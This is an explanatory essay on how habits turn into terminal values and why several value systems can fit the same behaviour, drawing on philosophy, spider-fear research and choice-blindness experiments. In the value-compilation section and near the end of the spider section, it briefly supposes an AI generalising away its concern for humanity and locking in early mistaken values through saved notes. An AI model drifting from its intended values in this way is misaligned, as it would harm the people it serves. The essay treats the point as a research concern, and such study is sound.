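# How one learned habit can become several different terminal values, and why value systems are underdetermined

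## How a habit can turn into a value

Value formation is the process by which a mind comes to want things for their own sake. A newborn has reflexes, appetites and a few built-in interests, and experience adds many habits, fears and rules of thumb. These learned tendencies are called *heuristics*. A heuristic makes a person, an animal or a trained computer program act in a certain way in certain situations, without a stated goal. Adults also have goals, which are *instrumental values* if they hold them only because they lead to something else, and *terminal values* if they want them for their own sake.

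A habit can become a terminal value when a person looks at what they have been doing, reads a purpose into it, and adopts that purpose. They then pursue it directly, including in situations where the habit never operated. Several purposes usually fit the same habits but would lead the person to act differently next. This is a case of *underdetermination*, where the evidence fits two or more answers that differ in cases nobody has met yet.

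In *Value Formation*, Thane Ruthenis (2022) gives the example of a vain man who grew up rich. As a child he came to like things like expensive cars and silk pillows. Later he reflected on these likings and concluded that he valued status symbols. He still loves the cars and pillows, but only as status symbols, and he would now readily swap them for yachts and champagne, which would have made no sense to him as a boy.

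In Ruthenis's example, the man draws one conclusion about his values, but the same childhood would support others. In a rich household, the car that impresses the neighbours usually also has the softest seats and the handsomest bodywork, so a boy's habit of choosing it doesn't show which of these attracted him. He could equally have concluded that he values comfort, or beauty. Or he could have not generalised and decided that he just loves those cars and those pillows. While he stays in his parents' house, all four conclusions lead him to the same choices, but they would lead to different ones if someone made him an unusual offer.

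| What he decides he values | A yacht in exchange for the cars | Silk becomes cheap and common | A softer pillow made of ugly foam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Accepts, if yachts impress people more | Loses interest in silk | Refuses |
| Comfort | Accepts, unless he gets seasick | Keeps his silk pillows | Accepts |
| Beauty | Wants to see the yacht first | Keeps his silk pillows | Refuses |
| Those very objects | Refuses | Keeps his silk pillows | Refuses |

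One of these may have been what he wanted all along. If so, a closer look at the boy might have shown it, for example if he sulked when the comfortable car had the wrong badge. But he may also have been choosing whatever was available, in which case the grown man is making up a value, because there is no earlier one to recover.

### Means and ends

Status is an odd thing to treat as a terminal value, since people often want it for what it gets them. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) explains the difference between the two kinds of value with the example of a sister who has pneumonia. Her brother wants to give her penicillin only because he expects it to cure her. If he expected it to kill her, he would fight just as hard to keep it away from her. His wish that she live doesn't depend on expecting her survival to lead to something else.

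Yudkowsky then writes down a very simple decision-maker in which the two kinds of value cannot get mixed up. It has a list of possible actions, a list of possible outcomes, a utility function U that scores each outcome, and a probability function P for how likely each outcome is given each action. It picks the action with the highest expected utility:

EU(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O | A), where the sum runs over all outcomes O.

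Suppose the sister's survival has a utility of 1 and her death 0, and that she survives with probability 0.9 if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she doesn't. Then giving the drug has an expected utility of 0.9 and withholding it 0.3. U contains the terminal values. Instrumental values are not represented separately; they follow from P, the beliefs about what leads to what. If the brother comes to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, he will no longer value the drug, even though U has not changed.

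This formula has no term for habits. A habit has the form "in this situation, do that", so Ruthenis writes heuristics as functions from some part of the agent's picture of the world to recommended actions. Training or evolution kept the habit because it correlated with reward, but the agent need not know that. Reading a purpose into a habit means choosing a U that, combined with the person's beliefs, would have led them to act in the same way, and many different choices of U would fit.

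People don't seem to keep good records of which things they value for their own sake and which they value as a means to something else. Yudkowsky observes that "We should ban guns" and "we should save lives" feel alike as moral beliefs, although supporters of a ban mostly want it because they think it saves lives. A person can probe the difference by asking whether they would still want something if it no longer led to something else. He calls this work error-prone "cognitive archaeology". The term partly fits, but there may be no earlier preference to find. When the vain man asks himself whether he would want a silk pillow that no guest ever saw, he might be recovering an old preference or deciding for the first time.

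The answer matters because a value applies in more situations than a habit does. Francesco Rigoli (2021), in *The psychology of ultimate values*, defines ultimate values as abstract rules or goals that transcend specific contexts. The boy's liking for silk couldn't help him choose a boat, but once he values status, he can choose the boat that would give him more of it.

### Mill on money

The observation that a means can become an end is at least as old as John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism* (1863). In its fourth chapter, Mill defends the doctrine that people desire only happiness, so he has to explain why they also desire virtue, fame and money. His clearest example is money, which he says is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles and is worth only what it buys. Yet people come to desire it "in and for itself". Their desire to possess it is often stronger than their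 desire to spend it, and keeps growing while their desires for the things it could buy fade.

Mill explains the miser's desire by association. Money has accompanied the satisfaction of so many other desires that the miser comes to want money itself. Mill concludes that money has become a part of the miser's happiness. G. E. Moore, in the *Hedonism* chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), called this a "naked and glaring contradiction" of Mill's argument that pleasure is the only thing people desire. Moore may well be right about the doctrine, but his objection doesn't refute Mill's observation about misers.

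Later in the chapter, Mill says that people continue from habit what they once did from some motive. They first will a thing because they desire it, but once the purpose has become habitual, they often desire it only because they will it. Mill adds that a result of habit "affords no presumption of being intrinsically good".

The psychologist Gordon Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, turned the same thought into a general theory. He argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but no longer depend on them, so the connection is only historical. For example, a man who first went to sea to earn a living may still crave the sea after becoming a wealthy banker. A student who picks a subject because it pleases his parents or meets at a convenient hour may end up absorbed in it for life. Allport also cites animal experiments in which rats that learned a habit when hungry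 often performed it when full, and rats that had learned a long path to food kept using it for a time after learning an easier one. These experiments support his theory about motives less well than the sailor example does, because they show that a habit can outlast its motive, but a well-fed rat may run a maze without wanting anything.

Mill's and Allport's accounts don't require anyone to interpret anything. Long association or practice attaches the desire to the object that was present. The vain man would therefore end up loving cars and pillows for themselves, and he would turn down the yacht. In Ruthenis's account, his desire shifts from the objects to what they had in common. The same childhood can therefore produce different values, depending on which process is at work.

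Association does not remove the ambiguity either. Allport writes of the banker's "hunger for the sea", but the banker might actually miss the danger, the company of a crew, or being far from home. A cruise would help him find out, because he would be at sea with little danger and no crew to work with.

### Imputing a purpose to one's own past

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *Do humans derive values from fictitious imputed coherence?* (2022) hypothesizes that people acquire many of their values by interpreting their past behaviour as if a single coherent agent had produced it. In effect, a person infers what such an agent would have been trying to do, adopts that as their own goal, and pursues it more deliberately and effectively than before. Benson-Tilsen calls the result a "Fictitious Imputed Adopted Telos", or FIAT (*telos* is Greek for purpose). The goal is "imputed" because the person reads it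 into behaviour that the pursuit of that goal did not produce.

The process begins with whatever pushes behaviour in some direction from the start. People turn away from pain and look for food when hungry, and newborns look at faces more than at scrambled faces. On this hypothesis, a person notices the direction of such a push, adopts it as a goal, and goes further in it. The goal changes their behaviour, which gives them something new to interpret, and the process repeats. They also interpret other people, especially parents and leaders, and adopt the goals they see in them.

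The idea could explain the fear of death. A child avoids pain, illness, getting lost, being trapped and being alone without any concept of death. Death resembles an extreme version of all of these, so a wish not to die would make sense of these aversions together. Natural selection can't build the concept of death into a newborn's brain, but it could supply the separate aversions and a tendency to look for what they have in common.

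Benson-Tilsen offers the love of money as another possible case. A man might spend twenty years earning money to keep his family safe. On Mill's account, he gradually comes to value money for itself because he associates it with everything it paid for. On Benson-Tilsen's account, he looks back over those years, sees someone who was after money, and carries on as that person. But he could instead see someone who was after his family's safety, in which case he would retire.

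Benson-Tilsen leaves open which of the two the vain man will see. He writes that "Interpretation needs a criterion", crediting the remark to "S.E." (presumably Sam Eisenstat, whom he thanks for conversations), and his closing questions include how people do or should choose among the possible interpretations. Without a criterion, the hypothesis predicts only that the vain man will adopt some interpretation of his childhood, not which one. Steve Petersen (2020) meets the same problem in *Machines learning values*, where he asks how an intelligent system could learn its final values at all. Judging one supposedly final value against another seems to require a further standard. If that standard is one of the agent's own values, its origin needs explaining too.

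A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's essay suggests a partial answer. People form hypotheses about everything, the commenter argues, including their own goals. A moral principle becomes more credible when it makes sense of judgments a person already holds, much as a scientific hypothesis does when it predicts facts. This would explain why nobody adopts a purpose that accounts for only a tenth of what they do. It doesn't explain how someone in the vain man's position would choose between two purposes that account for everything equally well.

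The hypothesis is also hard to test, and Benson-Tilsen says that even calling it a hypothesis may be presumptuous. He does distinguish it from one rival explanation, that people merely display a value to impress others. Someone doing that has less reason to act on the value when unobserved, whereas someone who has adopted it should continue. Other explanations are harder to distinguish from it, such as that a person is copying their neighbours or sticking with an old plan because switching is difficult.

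The most awkward rival explanation is that part of the person already wanted the thing tacitly, and reflection makes that want explicit. If so, the goal was never fictitious, and the person can be right or wrong about what it is. Benson-Tilsen thinks the two explanations might be hard to tell apart, and he doesn't settle what would make an imputed goal fictitious rather than real but tacit.

### Value compilation, step by step

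Ruthenis is more specific about the procedure. He calls it *value compilation*, which combines many heuristics into fewer, more abstract goals. (*Value systematization* (Ngo 2023) describes a closely related process in which an agent comes to represent its earlier values as special cases of simpler, broader ones.) Ruthenis wrote with artificial intelligence in mind but draws nearly all his examples from people. His model starts with a mind that has only heuristics and later acquires a general planner, which uses a picture of the world to work out how to reach a desired condition. The planner can't directly observe how the heuristics work, so it has to infer this from their effects, which it registers as urges and hunches.

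It begins by inferring what each heuristic aims at, from when the heuristic fires, what follows, and how it would respond in imagined situations. Ruthenis gives an example in a reply to a critic. Someone camping in an unfamiliar forest at night hears crunching noises and tenses up without knowing why. On reflection, they can first put the reaction into words as a rule about noises in the dark, and then guess that the rule is meant to keep a predator from taking them by surprise. Once they have that target, they can also watch for strange smells or moving grass, and avoid pitching the tent beside a loud waterfall. In a forest where they are almost certain there are no predators, they can ignore the alarm, because they now act on the target instead of the habit it came from.

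The planner still has to choose how far along the habit's chain of effects to look for a goal. Ruthenis expects it to settle on something near the habit, because a heuristic controls nearby things reliably and distant things only through a lot of noise. From someone's chess habits, you can infer that they aim to win at chess, but very little about why they took up the game. The inferred goal can therefore differ from whatever the training originally rewarded.

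Next the planner looks for a common target further downstream. Suppose two goals each keep a different condition near a preferred level, and together they hold a third condition steady. The planner guesses that both goals were meant to keep this third condition steady, and adopts that as a new goal about as strong as the two combined. It then treats the original targets only as means. In the same way, the vain man comes to value his cars and pillows as tokens of status.

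Often there is no common target. Ruthenis's example is a person's taste in fruit and their opinion of the Oxford comma, which can coexist. If two goals conflict, the planner trades them off by strength. Each heuristic responds more strongly the further the situation is from its target, and the planner tries to minimize the expected total of these responses. Ruthenis admits that he found no compact general description of how such conflicts are resolved. If two goals are directly opposed and one is always stronger, the weaker one disappears. The planner then repeats the procedure on the resulting goals until it has a single goal or a short list.

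When a goal fails, a person can also break it back down into the wishes that formed it. A smoker who wants to stay healthy might find that the wish to smoke combined two others, wanting a way to relax under stress and wanting to feel cool. They can then form a new goal from those two wishes. Ruthenis suggests a fabulous fidget toy. Loss of faith works the same way on a larger scale. When a believer who cared about God concludes that God doesn't exist, the goal refers to nothing. They can ask what led them to care in the first place, perhaps a wish for a higher purpose or for belonging in their community, and pursue that elsewhere. Different former believers might choose different replacements, such as a political movement or a choir.

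Ruthenis acknowledges that several end results can fit one starting set of heuristics. The result can also vary with the order in which a person combines their goals and with any preferences they have about the process itself, such as refusing to consider any line of thought that ends in hating their friends. He thinks this variety is probably harmless in humans, since any of the results should fairly represent what the person wanted. That seems to conflict with his own example, because a life spent on status is very different from one spent on comfort, and he himself says the boy would not have understood the swap. He worries much more about an AI, which might start out valuing humanity, decide that humanity was only one instance of some broader principle, and trade it away "like a car for a yacht".

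Readers questioned whether the process would run to completion, and one asked why existing goals would allow a procedure that predictably overrides them. Ruthenis answered that an urge to escape immediate danger doesn't include any planning for its own long-term survival, and that the drive to compile might be in place before anything in the mind could resist it. But he granted that people do resist. Some distrust abstract arguments and stop early, and a few may refuse to start. He was also unsure which habits take part. After some hesitation, he said that even a knack for folding blankets counts as the seed of a value, though one too weak to get much representation.

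### When a reading is valid

To say when two readings are equally good, we need a more exact definition of "fits the habits". Let S be the set of situations a person has met so far, and let h(s) be what the habit made them do in situation s. For a *candidate value* V, a terminal value that might explain the habit, let a(V, s) be the act that would best serve V in s, given what the person believed and could do at the time. Then V is **valid** if a(V, s) is roughly the same as h(s) across the situations in S. Two valid candidates V and W are **incompatible** if a(V, s) and a(W, s) are different acts in some situation s outside S.

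The definition rules out many values. The vain man cannot validly conclude that he values thrift, because thrift would have led him to pass up the silk pillows every time. Validity also depends on beliefs, for the reason Yudkowsky gives. Safety from ghosts would be a valid reading of the pillows if the boy had thought that silk keeps ghosts away, but he didn't. The definition needs the word "roughly" because habits are noisy. If a value had to match the habit perfectly, hardly anything would qualify except "do whatever the habit does", while a very loose standard would let in nearly everything.

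A candidate can be valid even if it didn't cause the habit and wouldn't be good or wise to adopt. The goal of Benson-Tilsen's coherent agent can be valid in this sense even if the agent is purely fictional. Incompatible values also may never lead to different choices in practice. If nobody ever offers the man a yacht or an ugly pillow, and silk stays expensive, he may never discover which of his possible values he has.

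Observing more habits rules out fewer explanations than one might expect. A love of speed alone would explain the cars but not the pillows. But people have more than one terminal value, and these values, together with some way of settling conflicts between them, make up a person's *value system*. A system that contains a love of speed and a separate love of softness explains both habits. The only reason to reject this system is a preference for fewer, broader goals, and that preference does not come from the boy's behaviour. A man with this value system would see no point in the champagne.

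## Fear of spiders

Someone who fears spiders may have only one tendency to interpret, the urge to back away when a spider comes near, whereas the vain man had a whole childhood of likings. Even this one urge can turn into several different values. The urge is common. Hoehl and colleagues (2017), in *Itsy Bitsy Spider…*, cite surveys in which more than a third of children and of adults reported a strong dislike of spiders and snakes, although clinical fears of these animals affect only 1 to 5 percent of people.

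### Five readings of one urge

Suppose a woman has backed away from every spider she has met, and now asks herself what she wanted. She might conclude that she wants to be safe and believes spiders are dangerous, so avoiding them is only an instrumental value. She might conclude that she wants distance from spiders for its own sake, or that she wants no spiders to exist. She might decide that she just wants not to feel afraid. Or she might decide that the urge to back away serves nothing she wants and is a fault to cure.

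All five conclusions are compatible with her backing away from the spider on the bathroom wall. We could tell them apart by how she responds if someone puts a spider in a sealed glass box on her desk, offers her a pill that permanently removes the fear, or shows her a button that kills every spider on Earth. We could also see how she responds to a simulation so realistic that her heart races, although she knows there are no spiders in the room.

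| What she concludes | Spider sealed in glass | Pill that removes the fear | Button that kills all spiders | Realistic simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wants safety and thinks spiders are dangerous | Keeps working | Refuses, because the fear warns her | Presses, unless she expects a plague of insects | Stays |
| She wants distance from spiders | Leaves the desk | Refuses, because she would let spiders come closer | Presses | Stays |
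| She wants no spiders to exist | Keeps working, but would rather it were dead | Doesn't mind either way | Presses | Stays |
| She wants not to feel afraid | Leaves the desk | Accepts | Presses, if there is no pill | Leaves |
| The urge is a fault | Makes herself stay | Accepts | Refuses | Stays, for practice |

If the woman wants distance from spiders for its own sake, she has a reason to refuse the pill. She can predict that without the fear she would stop keeping her distance, so the pill would make her calmer but worse at getting what she now wants.

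The five conclusions don't fit her past equally well. If she had wanted a world without spiders, she would have killed the ones she saw, unless they were out of reach or she couldn't bear to go near them. The conclusion about safety fits only if she believed at the time that the spiders could hurt her. The last conclusion isn't a candidate value, because it doesn't describe anything she wanted that would have made her back away.

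Fearful people's expectations about spiders help to separate the wish for safety from the wish not to feel afraid. *What's the Risk?* (Hengen and Alpers, 2019) surveyed 630 people online, most of them women, and asked how likely they thought various encounters and outcomes were. The 221 people with a high fear of spiders did not expect to meet spiders more often than the 320 with a low fear did. But they thought bodily harm, such as a bite, was more likely if they met one than the low-fear group did, and they rated their risk of panicking higher still. Across the whole sample, fear of spiders correlated at 0.84 with expecting to panic at a spider and at only 0.29 with expecting harm.

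This is some evidence for the wish not to feel afraid, but it is weaker than the two correlations make it seem. The harm scale combined two questions about spiders with four about snakes, which probably lowered its correlation with the fear of spiders. Anyone who scores high on a questionnaire about fear of spiders will also almost inevitably predict that a spider would frighten them. The fearful group expected more harm than the others, so some of them may simply have wanted to be safe.

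The woman's fear has other possible readings that are not in the table. In *Understanding animal fears*, people rated spiders as more disgusting (4.94) than dangerous (3.93), and snakes as more dangerous than disgusting. If the woman's urge is mostly disgust, a pill that removes only fear won't help her much. *Spider vs. guns* reports that some researchers have suggested people's fear of spiders is a generalized fear of scorpions, which look similar and are more dangerous. If she asked what her fear evolved for and accepted this answer, she might relax about spiders and start checking her boots for scorpions in the desert.

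### What infants do

Adults have had years to interpret their reactions to spiders, so it would help to know how infants react before they can reflect. On the traditional account, infants' first fears include snakes, spiders, heights and strangers. In *Fear in infancy*, LoBue and Adolph (2019) review the research and reject this account. They argue that researchers have mistaken a range of responses for fear, and that these responses vary by stimulus and depend heavily on context, learning and the stimulus's appearance.

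Babies notice snakes and spiders quickly, but they also reach out to touch them on a screen and peer into their tanks, often with their faces against the glass, according to a summary of LoBue and Adolph's review in the Child & Family Blog, *Fear of spiders, snakes & strangers come from parents, not evolution* (2020). LoBue and Adolph propose a stricter definition, in which fear requires a negative emotional reaction and at least one other response, such as avoidance or a faster heartbeat, and grows with the threat. Quick attention alone doesn't meet this definition. Researchers who set up a frightening situation and then see fear in the baby may be attributing to the baby what they would feel themselves.

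The experiments mostly fit this view. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Aren't Born Afraid of Spiders and Snakes* describes one in which infants as young as seven months watched a video of a snake beside one of something harmless, such as an elephant, while hearing a fearful or a happy voice. The infants looked longer at the snake when the voice was fearful but showed no sign of fear. Infants of six to nine months also show a larger drop in heart rate when they watch snakes than when they watch elephants, which a paper quoted in *Attention to snakes not fear of snakes* (2020) interprets as heightened attention.

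In *Young children's interest in live animals*, children between 18 and 36 months old could play with toys or approach live animals in cages, including a tarantula and a snake. UPI (2012) reported that the children preferred the tarantula and the snake to popular toys. The setup resembles the glass box on the desk, and the children didn't seem to want to keep their distance. However, LoBue pointed out that the cages made the setting safe, so the experiment doesn't show what the children would have done with a loose tarantula.

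The main evidence on the other side comes from infants' pupils. Hoehl and colleagues predicted that infants' pupils would widen more at pictures of spiders and snakes than at matched pictures of flowers and fish, and took their results to support an evolved sensitivity to these animals. In a commentary, Wolfgang Denzer (2018) objected that they had given no zoological or fossil evidence of how spiders and snakes had threatened early primates, and he questioned the link between wide pupils and fear. Pupils widen with arousal in general, so an excited infant might show the same response as a frightened one. The result is therefore compatible with a built-in interest that turns into fear later.

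Children seem to learn much of their intense fear from other people. According to the Child & Family Blog, 89 percent of intense fears in preschool children come from threatening talk by parents or friends, or from the media. Better information may also reduce fear. In *The influence of anthropomorphism on children's learning and attitudes toward snakes* (2024), 89 children aged four to six reported less fear of snakes after hearing a factual story about one. Every child heard some version of the story, though, so part of the drop may come from answering the same questions twice.

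Children don't simply copy how afraid their parents are. *From words to worries* compared families in the United States and Hong Kong. The American children were more afraid of spiders on average than the Hong Kong children (3.76 against 2.66), even though their parents were slightly less afraid (3.26 against 3.55).

Benson-Tilsen uses LoBue and Adolph's findings as a possible example of an imputed goal. A child pays special attention to spiders and later takes this as a sign that spiders are especially important to her. She then wonders why they matter, and Benson-Tilsen thinks danger would be a natural guess. If the child accepts that explanation, she ends up with the adult fear of spiders, even though she only stared at them as an infant.

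He then objects to his own story. The child could just as well guess that spiders are good to eat. Infants also stare at human faces, and few of them grow up to see faces as threats. He asks what the hypothesis would *not* explain, which is a fair question, because a hypothesis that can explain either fear or appetite from the same stare predicts neither.

Research on learned fears offers a partial answer. A child interprets her attention to spiders in light of how adults react. They shriek at spiders and tell her that spiders bite. Nobody tells her that faces bite, and faces usually come with food and comfort. In a family that eats tarantulas, she would have more reason to conclude that spiders are good to eat. But then the adults' behavior explains most of her interpretation, and her early attention to spiders may only help her learn more quickly whatever adults say about them.

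Benson-Tilsen describes the child as adopting the *value* that spiders are dangerous, but "spiders are dangerous" is a belief. It leads her to avoid spiders only because she also wants to be safe, which gives the first row of the table. If this belief and desire fully explained her avoidance, she should stop backing away once she learned that the spider in the bath was harmless. But many adults who know a spider is harmless still call someone else to remove it.

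### The order of experience

Ruthenis uses spiders to explain *path dependence*, which means that an outcome depends on the order in which things happened. Ruthenis imagines a person who likes looking at spiders, likes learning about spider biology, and wants to flee when a live spider is near. These three tendencies are equally strong.

Suppose a man lives in a country with few spiders and spends his days looking at pictures of them and reading about them online. He enjoys both and almost never has to flee a spider, so he combines the two likings into a single value, "I like spiders". Then he moves to a country full of spiders and is shocked to find that they frighten him. He might revise his value to "I like spiders, but only from a distance", or he might suppress the fear completely because it keeps conflicting with what he thinks he values. If he had met live spiders from the start, the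 fear would have balanced the two likings, and he might have concluded, "I guess spiders are kind of neat, but they freak me out".

It isn't obvious why the order should matter here. If each tendency has a strength of 1, "I like spiders" combines the two likings into a strength of 2 and outweighs the fear. But if someone had felt all three from the start, the two separate likings would also outweigh the fear by 2 to 1.

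A better explanation is that combining the likings extends them to new situations. The man liked pictures of spiders and facts about them, but "I like spiders" also covers the spider in the shower. This was a valid reading of his behaviour while he had seen spiders only in pictures and articles. Someone who had also fled from live spiders would not have adopted it, because it would not have fitted their behaviour. The man who moved adopted it while it still fitted everything he had done, and he now treats his fear as the exception.

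Both men would watch a documentary about spiders and avoid the cellar. But if a zoo offered each of them a job observing spiders through thick glass, the man who likes spiders from a distance would be delighted, while the man who is freaked out by them might ask to work with a different animal. If the first man had suppressed his fear instead, he might want to take the spiders out and hold them.

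*Fear inoculation among snake experts* provides some loosely related evidence. It found that experts who had encountered more snakes were less afraid of them, with correlations of about −0.44 and −0.50 on two measures of fear. This would be expected if good early experiences protect people from later fear. But people who are terrified of snakes rarely choose to work with them, so fear may have determined the number of encounters rather than the other way around.

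Ruthenis argues that accidents of timing need not fix a person's values, because someone who realizes they are confused can take a value apart, as the smoker did, and start again. The man who moved could set aside "I like spiders", consider all three tendencies together, and reach the conclusion he would have reached if he had grown up among spiders.

This works only if the original urges are still there. Ruthenis thinks that people who live by a new value for a while form habits around it. These new habits receive the reinforcement that used to sustain the old ones, which may die out. After twenty years of handling tarantulas, the man may have no fear left to reconsider. He also has to want to reconsider. If he is happy with his tarantulas, he may see no confusion to correct, even if an observer thinks he is living by a mistake he made as a teenager.

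Ruthenis doubts that path dependence applies in the same way to an AI model with frozen weights. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a model whose weights are frozen can still reason but can't form new habits. Any value it worked out would be only a conclusion, with no new habit to hold it in place, and its original heuristics would remain intact. A sufficiently intelligent model could discard a bad combination and start again repeatedly. Ruthenis therefore suggests that it might always arrive at the same values, whatever order it considered things in.

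He says only "perhaps", and there is reason for caution, because a model that saves its conclusions in notes and later treats them as settled could make an early mistake last without changing its weights. Even if the order made no difference, several answers could still fit the same heuristics. Someone who considers all three tendencies together could decide that he likes spiders but not their company, or that he likes biology and pictures and doesn't care about spiders as such, in which case, unlike the first, he would be just as happy with beetles.

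### Treating the fear as a fault

People with a phobia often don't turn their fear into a value. They may admit that they would do almost anything to avoid a spider and still wish they were different. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt provided terms for this kind of conflict. A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something, such as to leave the room. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a first-order desire.

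Frankfurt's best-known example is an unwilling addict, who wants the drug and also wants to abstain. He wants the desire to abstain to be the one that moves him to act, and when he takes the drug anyway, he feels overpowered. A woman who flees from a spider while wishing she could stay is in a similar position. Her wish is a *meta-preference*, a preference about her own preferences or how she revises them, and it gives her a reason not to adopt the purpose that her behaviour suggests.

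The philosopher Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that a second-order desire is still only a desire, and that Frankfurt hadn't shown why it should represent the person more than any other desire does. The woman might want to lose her fear only because her friends laugh at it. If so, she could just as well see her embarrassment as the problem and keep the fear.

In Ruthenis's model, such a wish has influence because it can interfere with the forming of values, whether or not it has any special authority. Ruthenis says that heuristics that can do this gain an advantage over those that can't. A fear of spiders can make someone run, but it usually doesn't concern what kind of person they should be. A wish to be brave does, so it may prevail even if it is much weaker than the fear when the spider appears.

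Fear of spiders is also unusually easy to reject. The obvious purpose to read into it is safety, which most people can pursue more effectively without the fear, since the vast majority of spiders are harmless to humans. A woman who thinks she avoids spiders for safety and then learns this no longer has a reason to keep away, but she still feels the urge. She may then move from the first row of the table to the last without changing her mind about what she wants. The fear also does harm. A definition of a phobia that ACSH's *Phobias Predict Mental Health Problems* quotes from a review requires, among other things, an unreasonable fear and significant distress or impairment.

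It is less clear how many people with phobias see their fear as unreasonable. The 1994 edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual required adults to recognize that their fear was excessive or unreasonable, so an adult who thought it justified did not strictly qualify. The 2013 edition instead asks the clinician to judge whether the fear is out of proportion to the actual danger. Hengen and Alpers note that phobic people may have limited insight into how irrational their expectations are. They cite a finding that even when no spider is present, phobic people give higher estimates of how likely they are to be bitten and how badly a bite would injure them. Someone who sincerely believes these estimates may still be acting on a wish for safety.

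The standard treatment, exposure therapy, requires a patient to act willingly against the fear. She approaches a spider in small steps, perhaps starting with a photograph, and stays at each step until the fear fades. *Specific phobias*, a review of the research, calls this the treatment of choice, with some reservations about its effectiveness. It is a slower version of the pill in the table, but the patient has to feel a good deal of fear along the way. A patient who valued distance from spiders for its own sake would have no reason to begin. One who wants not to feel afraid might accept more fear during treatment to have less of it later, so agreeing to treatment doesn't prove that she sees the fear as a fault. She may also decide that it is easier to avoid spiders by living on the tenth floor than to be treated.

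Which urge a person rejects may depend on which one came first. The man who loved spiders before he met one has good reason to see his fear as a fault, because it keeps him from something he already values. A woman who feared spiders first, and later finds that she can't stop watching videos of them, might consider her interest morbid and try to resist it.

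## Experiments in which people infer their values from what they did

The woman who asks what her fear of spiders was for cannot check her answer. Psychologists have partly avoided this problem by controlling what people have to interpret. They make someone choose between two things the person likes equally, or secretly change the record of what someone said, and then test whether the person's preferences change to match. If people do adopt attitudes because those attitudes make sense of their past conduct, as Benson-Tilsen's hypothesis requires, these experiments should show that change.

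### Self-perception and dissonance

In 1967, the psychologist Daryl Bem proposed that people learn about their own attitudes much as they learn about other people's. According to his *self-perception theory*, people can't directly observe what causes their behaviour, so they watch what they do and guess. For example, a man who notices that he always buys brown bread concludes that he must like it.

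Bem offered this as an alternative to Leon Festinger's theory of *cognitive dissonance*. Festinger thought that people find it unpleasant when their actions clash with their beliefs and desires. They can't undo the action, so they change the beliefs or desires instead. Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, gives the example of someone who shoots a man and then decides that the man must have been a threat.

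Both theories can explain a classic experiment from 1956, in which people choose between two things they value about equally, such as a toaster and a radio. Someone who picks the toaster will afterwards rate it higher, and the radio lower, than before. Festinger's explanation is that this eases the discomfort of having given up a good radio. Bem's is that the person saw themselves take the toaster and concluded that they like it. Cushman thinks two findings count against Bem. Dissonance does feel unpleasant, and people also choose the toaster more often later, so their preference has changed and not only their description of it. The second point seems weaker to me, since anyone who has concluded that they like the toaster has a reason to pick it again.

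In another experiment, Tali Sharot and colleagues tricked people into believing that they had made a subliminal choice between two holiday destinations, such as Greece and Thailand. Falsely telling people that they had chosen Greece was enough to make them like it more, even though they had expressed no preference.

Noisy ratings can make it look as if choosing changed a person's liking when it didn't. Suppose a woman's real liking is 7 for the toaster and 5 for the radio, but her ratings are noisy and she gives both a 6. The experimenter concludes that she likes them equally. She picks the toaster, and when she rates the two again, her most likely ratings are 7 and 5. The gap has grown from 0 to 2, although her liking never changed. Chen and Risen made this objection in 2010, and it applies to decades of earlier experiments. Lee and Holyoak (2023) report in *Transient Value Refinements During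 Deliberation Facilitate Choice* that many later studies have controlled for the problem and still found a real change.

Lee and Holyoak also looked at when the change happens. They had 178 people rate 100 snacks online, choose between them in 50 pairs, and rate them all again. Some participants also rated both snacks in each pair while they were choosing. These participants' ratings of the two snacks had already moved apart before they reported a choice, and the ratings moved part of the way back in the final round. Someone torn between crisps and nuts apparently exaggerates the difference until the choice becomes easy. At least some of the change therefore helps people decide, and can't be an inference from a decision they have already made.

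A different problem emerged in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (2024), in which David Vaidis and colleagues had 4,898 people in 39 laboratories write essays. Some argued against their own opinion after the experimenter stressed that they were free to refuse, and others did so with little choice. Both theories predict that the first group should change their minds more, because an essay written with little choice reveals little about its writer and needs little justification. The researchers found no significant difference between the two groups. But people who had argued against their own opinion ended up with different attitudes from people who had written about something neutral, so producing the arguments may matter more than choosing to produce them.

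### Moral answers reversed by a trick

Researchers in Sweden found a more direct way to give people a false record to interpret. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes their first experiment, in which people picked the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice while holding the photograph. In three of 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the rejected face instead. People failed to notice 87 percent of these swaps at the time, a failure called *choice blindness*. Some explained their choice by citing features that only the rejected face had.

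Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried the same thing with moral opinions. They recruited 160 people, aged 17 to 69, who were walking through a park. Each participant got a clipboard with 12 statements to rate from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). One group of 81 rated general principles, such as the claim that a society should put its citizens' welfare before their personal integrity. The other 79 rated current controversies, such as whether governments should monitor email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

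Some of the statements on the first page were on a lightly glued slip of paper that covered reversed versions of them. When participants folded the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip came off and stuck to a patch of stronger glue. When they turned back to the first page, their ratings were unchanged, but someone who had agreed that email surveillance should be forbidden now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenter asked them to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which the trick had reversed.

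Participants corrected 44 percent of the reversed principles and 50 percent of the reversed issues, including cases where they said only afterwards that something had felt wrong. Those who objected on the spot generally blamed themselves, saying they must have misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale. Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one of their two reversals.

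They might have done so out of politeness and then argued for what they really thought. To check this, Hall and colleagues gave transcripts to three raters who didn't know the speakers' original answers. For 53 percent of participants, all three raters read at least one argument as supporting the opposite of the participant's original view. The strength of the arguments also tended to match the reversed ratings. The raters' scores correlated with those ratings at 0.71, compared with 0.59 for unaltered answers.

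Participants missed 31 percent of the reversals even when they had marked 1 or 9, the ends of the nine-point scale, and the average undetected reversal moved an answer by 4.4 points. People who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing reversals than the rest. But people noticed more often when they strongly agreed or disagreed with the particular statement, and politically active participants noticed more often when the statement was about a current issue.

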